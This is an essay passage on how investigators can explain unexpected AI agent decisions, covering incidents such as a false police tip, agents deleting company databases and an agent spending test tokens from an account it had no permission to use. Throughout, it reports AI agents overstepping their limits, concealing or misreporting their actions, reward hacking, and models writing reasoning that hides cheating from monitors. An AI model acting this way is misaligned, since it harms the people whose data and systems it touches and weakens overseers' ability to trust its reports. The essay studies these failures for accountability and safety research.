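Hempel and Oppenheim give the example of a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury dips briefly and then rises quickly. The heat reaches the glass first and makes it expand, which leaves more room for the mercury. Then the mercury warms up and expands more than the glass. Anyone who had known these laws and conditions beforehand could have used the same argument to predict the dip. Hempel and Oppenheim consider an explanation incomplete if it could not have served as a prediction.

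Even if they are right, an unforeseen decision can have an explanation. Their thesis concerns what someone could have deduced from all the conditions, and a developer never knows them all. The fares on the afternoon of the booking did not exist when the developer tested the agent, but an investigator could add them to the premises that evening.

Héder's own examples support this reply, although he uses them to show how little designers can foresee. Designers have to settle how a system will behave before they know the situations it will meet, a problem he calls the design-time knowledge gap. He imagines two self-driving cars that are identical except that one is bright yellow and the other pale grey. The grey car has a worse safety record among pedestrians. The design documents did not distinguish between the cars, so nobody planned for the difference. But investigators who compare the cars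 afterwards find that pedestrians see the grey one less easily, and they conclude that the colour is the cause because nothing else differs. In another example, a car's computer slows down when it is hot, so the car may recognise the same object less well on some occasions than on others. Héder says that designers cannot foresee these variations. A record of the processor's temperature could still help to explain one later.

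The philosopher Michael Scriven attacked the thesis itself in 1959, using the example of paresis. Paresis is a brain disease that only people with untreated syphilis develop, and most of them never do. A doctor who knows that a patient has untreated syphilis should therefore predict that the patient will not get paresis. If the patient does get it, the doctor will explain it by the syphilis. Scriven concluded that an explanation can be sound even if nobody could have used it to predict the event.

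Hempel replied in 1965 that syphilis does not adequately explain why a patient develops paresis. A person must buy a ticket to win the Irish Sweepstake, but the ticket does not explain why one particular buyer won. A full explanation would identify what separates the syphilis patients who develop paresis from those who don't, and a doctor who knew that could predict which patients would develop it.

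Much of this disagreement disappears once the comparison is explicit, as Bas van Fraassen pointed out in 1980. The syphilis explains why this patient has paresis and a healthy neighbour does not, but not why this patient has it and another person with syphilis does not. Suppose that the booking agent checks other airports in 3 per cent of runs when the direct flight is expensive and in 0.1 per cent when it is cheap. A developer should predict that it won't check them, even when the flight is expensive. Yet the high fare makes checking thirty times as likely, so it is a good explanation of why the agent behaved differently from one that saw a cheap fare. It doesn't explain why the agent checked on this run and not on an identical one the day before. The only difference between those runs may be the software's random draw. An engineer who had stored the number that started the draw could reproduce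 the run exactly, but few people would be satisfied with a different random number as the explanation.

It is also possible to predict something without explaining it. A falling barometer reading can be used to predict a storm, but it doesn't cause the storm. Similarly, the forecast of about 100 wrong-date bookings a day doesn't explain why they happen. Hempel himself left open whether every sound prediction provides an explanation.

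### What makes an explanation good?

A faithful explanation names the factors that produced the decision, but many false explanations sound just as good. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, tells Communications of the ACM that an image-recognition system develops something like a gut instinct for cats. A person can point to the ears and the tail afterwards, but this "doesn't actually explain why you recognized it as a cat". The magazine adds that a favourable explanation will be especially tempting when the developer may be liable for the harm. In *Why did my model do that?*, researchers practised on cases where a model's act had several plausible motives, because an investigator must be able to rule out a bad motive as well as confirm one.

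An explanation can be faithful and still leave out something important. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic first attributed this largely to the circumstances. Because of a misunderstanding with the company that ran the tests, Anthropic's instructions had wrongly told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, so the models treated real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic's later investigation also found problems in the models themselves, which tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet and were willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. The original explanation still holds, but anyone who relied on it alone would have corrected the instructions without addressing the models' recklessness. Since no explanation is complete in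 every respect, the practical test of an explanation is whether what it omits would change what people do next.

The explanation also has to be useful to the person who asked for it, which is harder than it sounds. When Winikoff tested his explanations on people, he found some evidence that they preferred the contrastive ones and trusted the system more after reading them. But he found no clear benefit from giving an explanation at all, and in some situations a full explanation did worse than none. Trust is also a doubtful measure, because a false explanation can raise it too. The US defence research agency DARPA planned a better test for its explainable AI programme, which was whether users could predict, after an explanation, if the system would perform a new task correctly. By that standard, a good explanation of one unforeseen decision should help users anticipate later ones.

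### The false tip in Philadelphia

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. "I may have information regarding this case," it wrote, claiming to have seen someone who matched the description near a street named on the page. The tip went to spam and never reached detectives. Anthropic found it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Two days later, the company published a report on this and several other incidents.

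The circumstances are the best-supported part of the explanation. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the report's account of the test, in which the model was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". The pages were live, and one had a tip form. The instructions banned logins, new accounts, the use of personal data, purchases and "destructive" submissions, but did not forbid submitting a form. This explains how a test could reach the police, and the random selection explains why it reached Philadelphia's police rather than another city's.

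It is less clear that the gap in the instructions explains why the model pressed the button. A careful reader might have counted a false police tip as "destructive". Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* also describes a separate test in which the same model was told to stop before the final submission but submitted the form several times, apparently because it expected another confirmation page. So a rule against submitting forms might not have prevented the tip. Anthropic could investigate by adding the rule and rerunning the test on a harmless copy of the page.

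The evidence about the model's reasons is weaker. Anthropic concludes from the transcript that the model seemed to be producing example content rather than trying to deceive anyone, but says further analysis may change this view. The tip mentions a matching description, although the page described no suspect, and asks the police to get in touch, although the model left the optional name and contact boxes blank. A model writing a typical tip without attention to the case might do this, which fits Anthropic's conclusion. But a human hoaxer might send the same message, and the ban on personal data could explain the blank boxes. The example-content reading also explains the writing of the tip better than its submission, because a completed but unsent form would have been an example too. The model may have sent the tip partly because the test asked it to perform its tasks as well as invent them.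 The Russian report *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026) relays Anthropic's caution that a model's own explanations can't reliably establish its motives by themselves. Experiments are needed to test whether models' stated reasons are true.

Explanations based on training history are conjecture so far. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), Anthropic attributes most of the incidents in its report to "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task and works around a restriction instead of stopping. This fits another case in the report well, in which a model submitted a real government form after the practice copy failed to load, but it fits the tip poorly because nothing had blocked the task. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, writes in PhillyVoice that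 training may have rewarded cutting corners, and that the model treated anything not on its list of forbidden actions as acceptable. Both ideas are plausible, but neither comes from an examination of this model's training.

The public facts about that training are too general to answer the question. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* lists public web text up to February 2025 and data from other companies, contractors, consenting users and Anthropic itself. A model could easily learn what a tip sounds like from so much web text, but that doesn't explain why it would send one.

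Anthropic has stronger evidence about training in general. ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* (2026) reports an experiment in which the company deliberately trained a model on 80 of its real training environments where reward hacking had occurred or was possible. In simulations, the model then attacked outside systems and tried to alter its own scoring. It had not behaved similarly before this training. An explanation from training history needs this kind of before-and-after comparison. But Anthropic published the result before it found the Philadelphia tip, and nobody has reported a similar experiment on the tendency to submit invented forms.

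Explaining the decision by its internal mechanism would require measurements from inside the model, but Anthropic's published interpretation is based on the transcript, so any account of what was happening inside Haiku 4.5 when it pressed "submit" is a guess.

The police mostly wanted an explanation for the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident," which they called unacceptable. The tip had been in Anthropic's test records for 72 days before anyone there noticed it. No study of the model could explain that delay, or the decision to run such a test on live websites. People at Anthropic made those choices and can explain them as they would any others.

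### Do people explain themselves any better?

If a person had sent the tip, the police would have asked for a motive, not a brain scan. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and three colleagues argued that people often hold machines to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. In a 1977 experiment, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when asked to explain their choice. Zerilli and his colleagues conclude that machines should justify decisions at the same level as people do, by giving reasons, and they use Dennett's intentional stance to describe that level.

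They are right that a traveller or a loan applicant rarely needs the mechanism, and that demanding it can get in the way of a useful answer. But people's reasons have support that a model's reasons lack. A detective who hears a motive can compare it with what is already known about the person and about people in general. Lior points out that a human worker with the same list of prohibitions would have known not to send the police an invented eyewitness account. Nobody can take that background for granted in a model, so a listener learns less from "it was only an example" when it comes from a model than from a colleague.

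The comparison also assumes that an explanation's only purpose is to justify a decision. An engineer who wants to prevent another false tip needs to know what caused the last one, whether or not the stated reason would have been acceptable from a person. In *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making*, Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend a higher standard for algorithms in some situations.

The stockings experiment itself supports asking for more. Nisbett and Wilson learned that position mattered by comparing the choices of many shoppers; no single shopper could have told them. They could not rerun one shopper's choice with the stockings in a different order, but a developer that has kept the model, its inputs and its settings can do almost exactly that with a system's decision, at least if the outside world has not changed too much since.

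## Can the system itself say why it acted?

The simplest way to investigate an agent's unexpected act is to ask the agent about it. It will nearly always give a fluent, first-person answer, much as the shoppers did when Nisbett and Wilson asked them about the stockings. Two such answers became well known after agents deleted company databases.

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr.Ai. He had told it to make no more changes without his explicit permission. According to Hindustan Times' *Scary AI incident*, when he asked why, the agent replied that it had seen empty database queries, panicked and run commands without permission. It called the result a "catastrophic failure".

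In April 2026, an agent took nine seconds to delete the main database and backups of PocketOS, a Texas company that supplies software to rental businesses. The agent, the coding tool Cursor running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had been given a routine task. The founder, Jer Crane, asked it to explain itself. The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* reports that the agent produced what Crane called a "written confession", which listed the safety rules it had broken and admitted that it had guessed instead of checking.

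These confessions are weak explanations. Panic sounds plausible because it often causes human mistakes, but the word doesn't identify anything in the software that an engineer could examine. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, named more useful causes. The agent could reach the live database while it worked on a development version, and it lacked access to the right internal documents. In response, Replit began separating the two databases automatically. Crane also blamed the surrounding systems, which had allowed the deletion without requiring anyone to confirm it. Lemkin also reported that the agent had told him he could not restore his data, but he then restored it.

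### How the answer is produced

Suppose the traveller asks the booking agent, "Why did you book Porto?" The surrounding software adds this question to the end of the transcript and feeds the whole text to the model. The model writes its answer one fragment at a time, just as it would write an email about a refund. The software does not look up the reason for the booking, because it never stored one, apart from any reasoning text in the transcript.

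If the transcript shows an expensive direct flight and a cheap one to Porto, "I chose Porto because it was cheaper" is a likely continuation whether or not price determined the choice. A stranger who read the transcript could write the same sentence. Similarly, the PocketOS agent could list the rules it had broken by comparing its instructions with its actions. Its confession may therefore be quite reliable about what rules it broke, which Crane could check for himself, but much less reliable about why it broke them.

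The wording of the question also affects the answer. "Why did you destroy my data?" is more likely to prompt an apology than "What led to the deletion?" An investigator can ask the model each question several times, starting each time from a fresh copy of the same transcript. If the stated reasons contradict one another, some of them must be false. Agreement is weaker evidence that they are true, because the model may produce the same plausible story every time.

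But the model may have more information than a stranger reading the transcript would. It processes each fragment of the transcript through many layers of calculation, and later steps can draw on the intermediate results of earlier ones. When the same model processes the same text again, it gets essentially the same intermediate results as when it chose Porto. Those results may contain information about the cause even if no sentence in the transcript mentions it. Only experiments can show whether the model uses this information when it answers.

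Even this possible access can disappear. The deployer may have switched to a newer model by the time someone asks. On long runs, the software often replaces the older part of a transcript with a summary the model wrote, so the model later answers questions about its earlier actions from the summary alone.

The notes themselves can be misleading. In September 2026, OpenAI published six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour alongside *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. One concerned GPT-5.6 Sol, which during development wrote notes telling itself to conceal mistakes from users, according to Business Today's *From rogue uploads to hallucinated data*. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* describes an agent that could not find some historical data, so it proposed to invent plausible values and tell the user only if asked. Mediafax adds that OpenAI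 detected this kind of behaviour in 2.15 per cent of the summaries it monitored while training GPT-5.6 Sol, and in 0.27 per cent while training its successor, GPT-6 Astra.

### Three accounts of one act

An agent's account of its actions can come from three kinds of text, though news stories often quote any of them as its own explanation. The model writes a chain of thought before it acts, a final summary for the user when the task is over, and a self-report if someone asks about the act later. Only the chain of thought can have influenced the act, because the model wrote the other two afterward.

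In a case that OpenAI disclosed in 2026, a model's chain of thought and its final summary differed. On 26 June, a GPT-5.6 Sol model in internal training had to update a cryptocurrency trading prototype and install its programs on Sepolia, a network where developers test software for the Ethereum cryptocurrency. Installing a program there requires a fee in test tokens, which have no monetary value. OpenAI had not supplied a funded account. Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task* quotes OpenAI's report as saying that the company "gave no permission to spend funds from an account the model found independently". The model spent tokens from such an account anyway.

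In its reasoning, the agent asked whether using the funds was ethical, described them as "effectively abandoned" and the tokens as "valueless", and concluded, "Fine." Its final response left out where the money came from, according to Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto*. Anyone who read only that response would have seen a finished task. OpenAI discovered the incident on 25 September, 91 days after it happened, by the dates in Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical*.

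OpenAI concluded that the model had relied on its own estimate of the harm when it needed the account owner's permission. The model's reasoning supports this description of what happened, but it is less clear that the passage about ethics affected the decision. Tom's Hardware's *Crafty OpenAI agent willingly stole crypto from an account it didn't own* notes that the agent wrote "We can deploy!" before it raised the ethical question. The passage may have been a real check or a justification for a choice the agent had already made. OpenAI could investigate by replaying the run from just before the passage, on a sealed copy of the network, and telling the agent that the tokens are worth money. If the agent still spent them about as often, their lack of value was probably not the reason.

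The motive for the omission from the summary is also uncertain. Engadget writes that the agent hid the act, while Tom's Hardware suggests that it may have seen no need for further explanation. The omission is consistent with both accounts. The agent that proposed inventing data is a clearer case of concealment, because its notes contained the plan to keep the user uninformed.

If someone had later asked the cryptocurrency agent where the tokens came from, it would have given a third account. That account might well have been right about the source, since the transcript records the payment, but still wrong about why the agent spent them.

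Forkast reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a similar divergence in GPT-5.6 Sol, which frequently left cheating out of its summaries for users, or played it down, while calling it cheating in its chain of thought. The chain of thought was better evidence for investigators than the summaries, but that does not make it reliable, and researchers have also tested whether it names the real causes of a decision.

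### Reasoning that leaves out a cause

Researchers usually test whether a model can explain its own answers by adding a known influence to the prompt and checking whether the model's reasoning mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions, preceded by example questions and answers. In one version, the researchers rearranged the examples so that the correct answer was always (A). In another, the user suggested an answer. These changes biased the models towards wrong answers and lowered their accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The models wrote plausible arguments for the wrong answers. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported the biased answer and found only one that mentioned the bias.

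Those models are now old, and their developers had not trained them to reason at length. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, reports a similar test on models that did have such training. The researchers asked each question twice, once plainly and once with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. They kept the cases in which the model switched to the suggested answer. The hint had almost certainly caused the switch, so a faithful chain of thought should have mentioned it. Across six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Claude's unfaithful reasoning was on average longer than its faithful reasoning, so brevity alone doesn't explain the omissions.

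The team also trained models in six settings where a hint pointed to a wrong answer and the scoring program rewarded that answer. The models learned to give the rewarded answer on more than 99 per cent of the questions. In five of the settings, they mentioned doing this in fewer than 2 per cent of cases, so someone checking their reasoning for reward hacking would nearly always have missed it.

These results are less damaging than they look, because a model can use a hint like "the professor says C" without working anything out. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind and at METR separately tested tasks in which the model needed written steps to use the information. Google DeepMind's *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* found that models had great difficulty hiding the relevant reasoning. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*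 reports that models almost always revealed their use of a hint when the hint was complicated enough. This suggests that the booking agent's comparison of a dozen flight and train combinations would probably appear in its written reasoning, though a habit of looking at other airports in the first place might not.

Chain of thought has also helped to detect misconduct. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) used one OpenAI model to look for cheating by another on coding tasks. The monitor caught 95 per cent of the cheating when it could read the reasoning and 60 per cent when it saw only the actions. The researchers then penalised the model during training whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. With a strong enough penalty, the model went on cheating but stopped writing about it. Training a model's reasoning to look good can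 therefore make it useless as evidence.

When METR (2026) assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, it found that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour, but did so fairly openly. It gave OpenAI credit for not training against the chain of thought. METR argues that if these faults come to light, more dangerous ones probably would too. That is reasonable for faults that would show up in the same way, but it applies less to a model whose reasoning has become less informative.

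A system's reasoning can also mention a consideration that does not guide what it does. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes simulated security exercises in which the AI Security Institute checked whether GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside the exercise. In a subset of runs chosen because such attacks were more likely, Astra's reasoning considered the permitted scope every time, yet Astra often went on to exceed it. A reader who saw only the passages about scope might expect Astra to respect the limits. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. This comparison is good evidence that the vague instructions contributed to the attacks, whatever the reasoning in any one run may contain. Astra also often considered that the exercise might be simulated, and the Institute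 does not yet know how much this influenced its behavior.

### Can a model observe its own workings?

The hint experiments show that models omit causes, but not whether they could have reported them. A person adding 36 and 59 on paper can usually describe the method accurately, because they carried out each step deliberately. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it did this sum. One group of internal features estimated the total, another computed the last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

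The model had learned to add and to describe addition under different training pressures, and nothing required its description to match its method. It described a correct way to do the sum, but not the way it had actually used, so someone who checked only the arithmetic would have found no mistake.

Other experiments suggest that models have some real access to their internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic recorded the pattern of activity that a concept produces in a model. The pattern for capital letters, for example, was the difference between the model's activity for a text in capitals and its activity for the same text in ordinary type. He then added the pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best performers,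 noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials at the most effective strength. In successful trials, it reported an injected thought before it had written anything connected with the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own words.

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to asking why a system acted. He wrote an out-of-place word, such as "bread", at the start of the model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant it. Normally the model called the word an accident. But if Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the model's activity before the word appeared, the model tended to accept the word as intended, and sometimes invented a reason for it. The model's answer therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state, as well as on the visible text. The experiment also shows that the model can seem sincere when it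 claims an act that someone else performed.

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can accurately report the reasons for their choices. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose between options such as flats, loans and holidays according to randomly generated preferences. A model might, for example, give a flat's natural light three times the weight of its quietness. The researchers never told the models these weights, but when the models were later asked how heavily they had weighed each feature, their reports matched the weights far better than chance would predict. Training the models to report accurately improved their reports further, including on decisions outside that training.

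This is encouraging for the traveller's question about Porto, which also concerns how the agent weighed price against other things. But the researchers knew the right answer because they had chosen the weights. To train an agent to explain its real decisions, a developer first needs to know what caused a great many of them, and nobody knows the causes of most of those decisions.

### Training a model to confess

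Training a model to admit what it did is easier than training it to explain why. In OpenAI's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, Joglekar, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a version of GPT-5 follow its answer with a "confession" that listed the instructions it was supposed to follow, assessed whether it had followed them and mentioned any shortcuts or doubts. Another model graded the confession only for honesty, and the grade did not affect the reward for the original answer. A model that had cheated on a test could therefore admit it without losing the reward it had gained by cheating.

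In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4 per cent of runs. This figure counts all runs, including those in which the model behaved well, so the share of violations it concealed or missed depends on how often it misbehaved. That share would be one in ten if the model broke its instructions in 44 per cent of runs, and half if it did so in 8.8 per cent. The researchers attribute most of the missed violations to confusion, since a model that misunderstands an instruction won't know that it has broken it.

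These confessions differ from the ones Lemkin and Crane received because OpenAI trained the model to write them and measured their accuracy. Crane might have learned of the deletion sooner from a trained confession, but he would not necessarily have learned why the agent guessed, because the training rewarded accurate statements about compliance rather than causes.

### Astra's less revealing reasoning

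When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it disclosed that the model's reasoning was a worse guide to its behaviour than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is "less likely to include incriminating information" in its chain of thought and better at controlling what it writes there.

The evidence comes from tests of monitorability, meaning how well an observer can work out what a model did from the text it produced. Astra performed a task, and a second model read some of the resulting text and answered a question about Astra's behaviour. In some tests, for example, OpenAI added a hint and asked the monitor whether it had influenced the answer. The score multiplies two rates:

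score = (share of real cases detected) × (share of innocent cases cleared)

A monitor that detects 80 per cent of the real cases and clears 90 per cent of the innocent ones scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero because it clears no innocent cases.

Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of reasoning when the monitor could read only the chain of thought. Much of the drop occurred because Astra writes less reasoning, and sometimes none. When its reasoning was longer, most of the gap closed, but not in every test. In two of the tests, the information that OpenAI had added shifted Astra's answers, while its reasoning contained what OpenAI calls "an independent-looking rationale". Turpin and colleagues found the same failure three years earlier in models far less capable than Astra.

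In one of those two tests, on health questions, Astra's final answers acknowledged the added information more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. So the final answer isn't always the less honest of the two texts, though it was in the cryptocurrency case. An investigator should compare both texts.

OpenAI also measured how well the models could follow instructions about the form or content of their reasoning, such as a ban on certain words. Among chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 fragments long, Astra complied in 60.9 per cent of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1 per cent and the older GPT-5.5 in 1.7 per cent. In one example, the user asked a trivia question and told Astra to think about anything else. Astra answered correctly, but its reasoning described only sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug near a window, which does not explain how it reached the answer.

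The example is less alarming than it might seem, because recalling a fact takes little or no written reasoning. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide the steps of a hard problem inside unrelated text. But Astra can do much more than earlier models without writing out any reasoning. The chain of thought therefore has to be informative for a shrinking share of the tasks a model can do.

The change is easy to overstate. Most of the worrying results come from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, and OpenAI's other tests found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions. In the ordinary tests, monitors with access to the reasoning still did substantially better than those with access to only the actions. In tests of deliberate sabotage, monitors with access to the actions did much better than those with access to only the reasoning, and a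 specialised monitor with access to both caught nearly every attempt.

OpenAI doesn't yet know why Astra controls its reasoning so well. The company is fairly confident that it did not significantly reward or punish the reasoning directly during training, and quite confident that the model's new architecture is not the cause. That architecture, called looped transformers, runs text through the same layers of calculation repeatedly, so a model can do more work before it writes anything. According to Fortune (2026), several outside safety researchers feared that other companies would copy the design and extend it until models reasoned in ways that people could not read at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, called for an industry-wide standard on keeping reasoning monitorable.

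Gizmodo points out that OpenAI researchers, including Jakub Pachocki, helped write a 2025 paper that described chain of thought as a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents. OpenAI now plans to investigate alternatives that use measurements from inside the model. It also promises not to accept further losses beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour extends to unfamiliar situations.

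## What can be reconstructed from records and from inside the model?

Investigators can study an unexpected decision without relying on the system's own account of it. Records made at the time show what the system received and did. If the developer has kept the model, engineers can also run it again with one thing changed, measure its internal activity, or search for the training data that led to a recurring behavior. These methods get closer to the causes in roughly that order, but they also require more resources and give less certain results.

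### A crash reconstructed from logs

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's experimental driving software struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), sets out what the software did second by second. The car located objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Its software labelled each object, predicted its path, and stored the label and the prediction.

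| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
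| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software never labelled the woman a pedestrian. More importantly, it predicted an object's movement from its earlier positions, but discarded those positions whenever the label changed. So after each new label, it usually treated her as stationary, although she was walking across the road. When a label lasted a little longer, the software predicted that she would travel along the lane as a vehicle or bicycle would.

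By the time the software determined that she was in the car's path, avoiding her would have required harder braking than Uber allowed it to use. Uber had also programmed a one-second pause before any emergency braking because it was worried about false alarms. When the pause ended, the software sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The car hit her at 39 mph.

This explanation identifies rules that engineers could change, which makes it more useful than saying "The car did not recognise a pedestrian", although that is also true. Uber later removed the pause and made the software keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes.

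The investigators could also check one record against another. Volvo, which built the car, had its own data recorders, and their readings matched Uber's where the two overlapped. The operator in the driver's seat told investigators she had been using the system's tablet moments before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no interaction then. A camera showed her looking down for about five of the last six seconds, and a streaming service's records showed a television programme playing on her account throughout the trip. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as the source of several contributing factors.

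The NTSB attributes the missing "pedestrian" label to a design that didn't account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. But the table doesn't show what in the sensor data made the software switch the label from "vehicle" to "bicycle" 2.6 seconds before impact. A log contains only what someone chose to store, often each component's output without the calculation behind it.

### Explaining an agent from its transcript

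A language-model agent's transcript is harder to use than the Uber log because much of it is ordinary prose, and it can run to hundreds of pages. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that turns such transcripts into explanations for users. The program converts the transcript into a standard list of steps and splits the user's goal into requirements that someone could check separately, such as "three nights" and "under £600 in total".

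For each requirement at each step, a language model then answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the agent's next action treats the requirement as settled, whether the agent's own text contains evidence that it is settled, and whether the results from its tools contain such evidence. Each "yes" needs a pointer to a supporting passage, and ordinary code rejects unsuitable pointers. Four of the eight possible combinations of answers are mismatches between behaviour and evidence. For example, if the booking agent paid before it had found any price for the train south, the program would mark the budget requirement as "ungrounded".

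To test the program, people wrote reference reports by hand for 32 of the 548 transcripts. The program's reports scored an average of 0.816 out of 1 against these. When the same language model had to write the whole report in one attempt, it scored 0.061. This gap probably exaggerates the difference in understanding, because a single error made a whole entry count as wrong, and the researchers had designed the report format around their own method.

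In the same study, when the language model explained a transcript directly, people rated 73 per cent of its explanations positively for completeness but judged 46 per cent unfaithful to the transcript. Such explanations could easily mislead a reader who doesn't see the transcript.

"Faithful" here means true to the transcript, which is a weaker standard than identifying the factors that produced the decision. An account of the Porto booking could list the high direct fare, the search for other airports and the payment in the right order without establishing that the fare caused the search. Vineis and colleagues also stress that their method can explain only behaviour and evidence in the transcript.

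### Finding the step that went wrong

When a run ends badly, engineers usually want to find the step that ruined it. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave this step an exact definition for groups of agents that take turns. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Suppose someone replaces agent i's mistake at step t with a correct action, and later steps adjust to the correction. Call the new run τ′. The mistake is decisive if

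Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts, though this rule is only a convention. If one agent misreads a fare and another fails to check it, the rule assigns the failure to the first agent, even though either could have prevented it.

Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failed runs in the Who&When dataset. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the decisive mistakes, or 27 minutes per run, and were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their first labels. They worked from the logs and the websites that the agents had visited, so each label is an expert's judgement of what would have happened if the mistake had been corrected. The researchers then asked language models to find the same mistakes. The best results were 53.5 per cent accuracy in identifying the agent responsible and 14.2 per cent in identifying the step where the mistake occurred.

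Later methods do better. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first maps which earlier steps each step drew information from, then traces suspicious steps forwards to the failure and backwards to their sources. In one run, the agents had to count the films common to two top-ten lists. One agent retrieved a table that correctly placed *Demon Slayer* tenth, but another left the film out when it compared the lists, so the group answered five instead of six. *DeFA* identified the comparison as the source of the failure, as the experts had.

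With its best model, the newer method identified the right agent in 72.3 per cent of the Who&When runs and the exact step in 52.7 per cent. A single prompt to the same model scored 62.5 and 17.9 per cent. But the single prompt came within three steps of the mistake 68.5 per cent of the time, against 71.7 per cent for the newer method, so it is nearly as good for an engineer who will read that part of the transcript anyway. The exact step matters more when neighbouring steps belong to different agents, especially if different companies supplied them.

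A larger model isn't enough to solve the problem. *FALAT* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4, the strongest model tested without a special search method, found the step in 38.8 per cent of the automatically generated systems' runs but only 18.9 per cent of the hand-built system's. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026), one model did worse on the automatically generated systems' runs than a version a third its size.

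The correct answer also becomes less certain in longer runs. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) measured agreement between three human labellers on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement was 0.91 on customer-service and similar tasks, which averaged 29 steps, and 0.67 on coding tasks, which averaged 120. Some of the difference may come from the subject matter rather than the length. Lower agreement also limits automatic methods, which can hardly be more accurate than the labels used to score them.

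Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by causing the mistake themselves. *ReCast* (2026) describes a larger dataset, Who&When Pro, built by inserting one error into each of many successful runs and keeping the 12,326 runs that then failed. The cause of each failure is therefore known, but the insertion can leave traces. In the runs of one text-game agent, no reasoning followed the inserted error. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that picking the last step with any reasoning identified the error 99.7 per cent of the time. Models trained on these labels learned this shortcut, and adding reasoning after the error lowered their accuracy by up to 99 points. High scores on such data may therefore be a poor measure of how well a method would investigate a real incident.

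All these methods also assume that something went wrong. The Porto booking met the budget and may have been sensible, so there may be no mistake to find, but the traveller still wants to know why the system made the booking.

### Running the decision again

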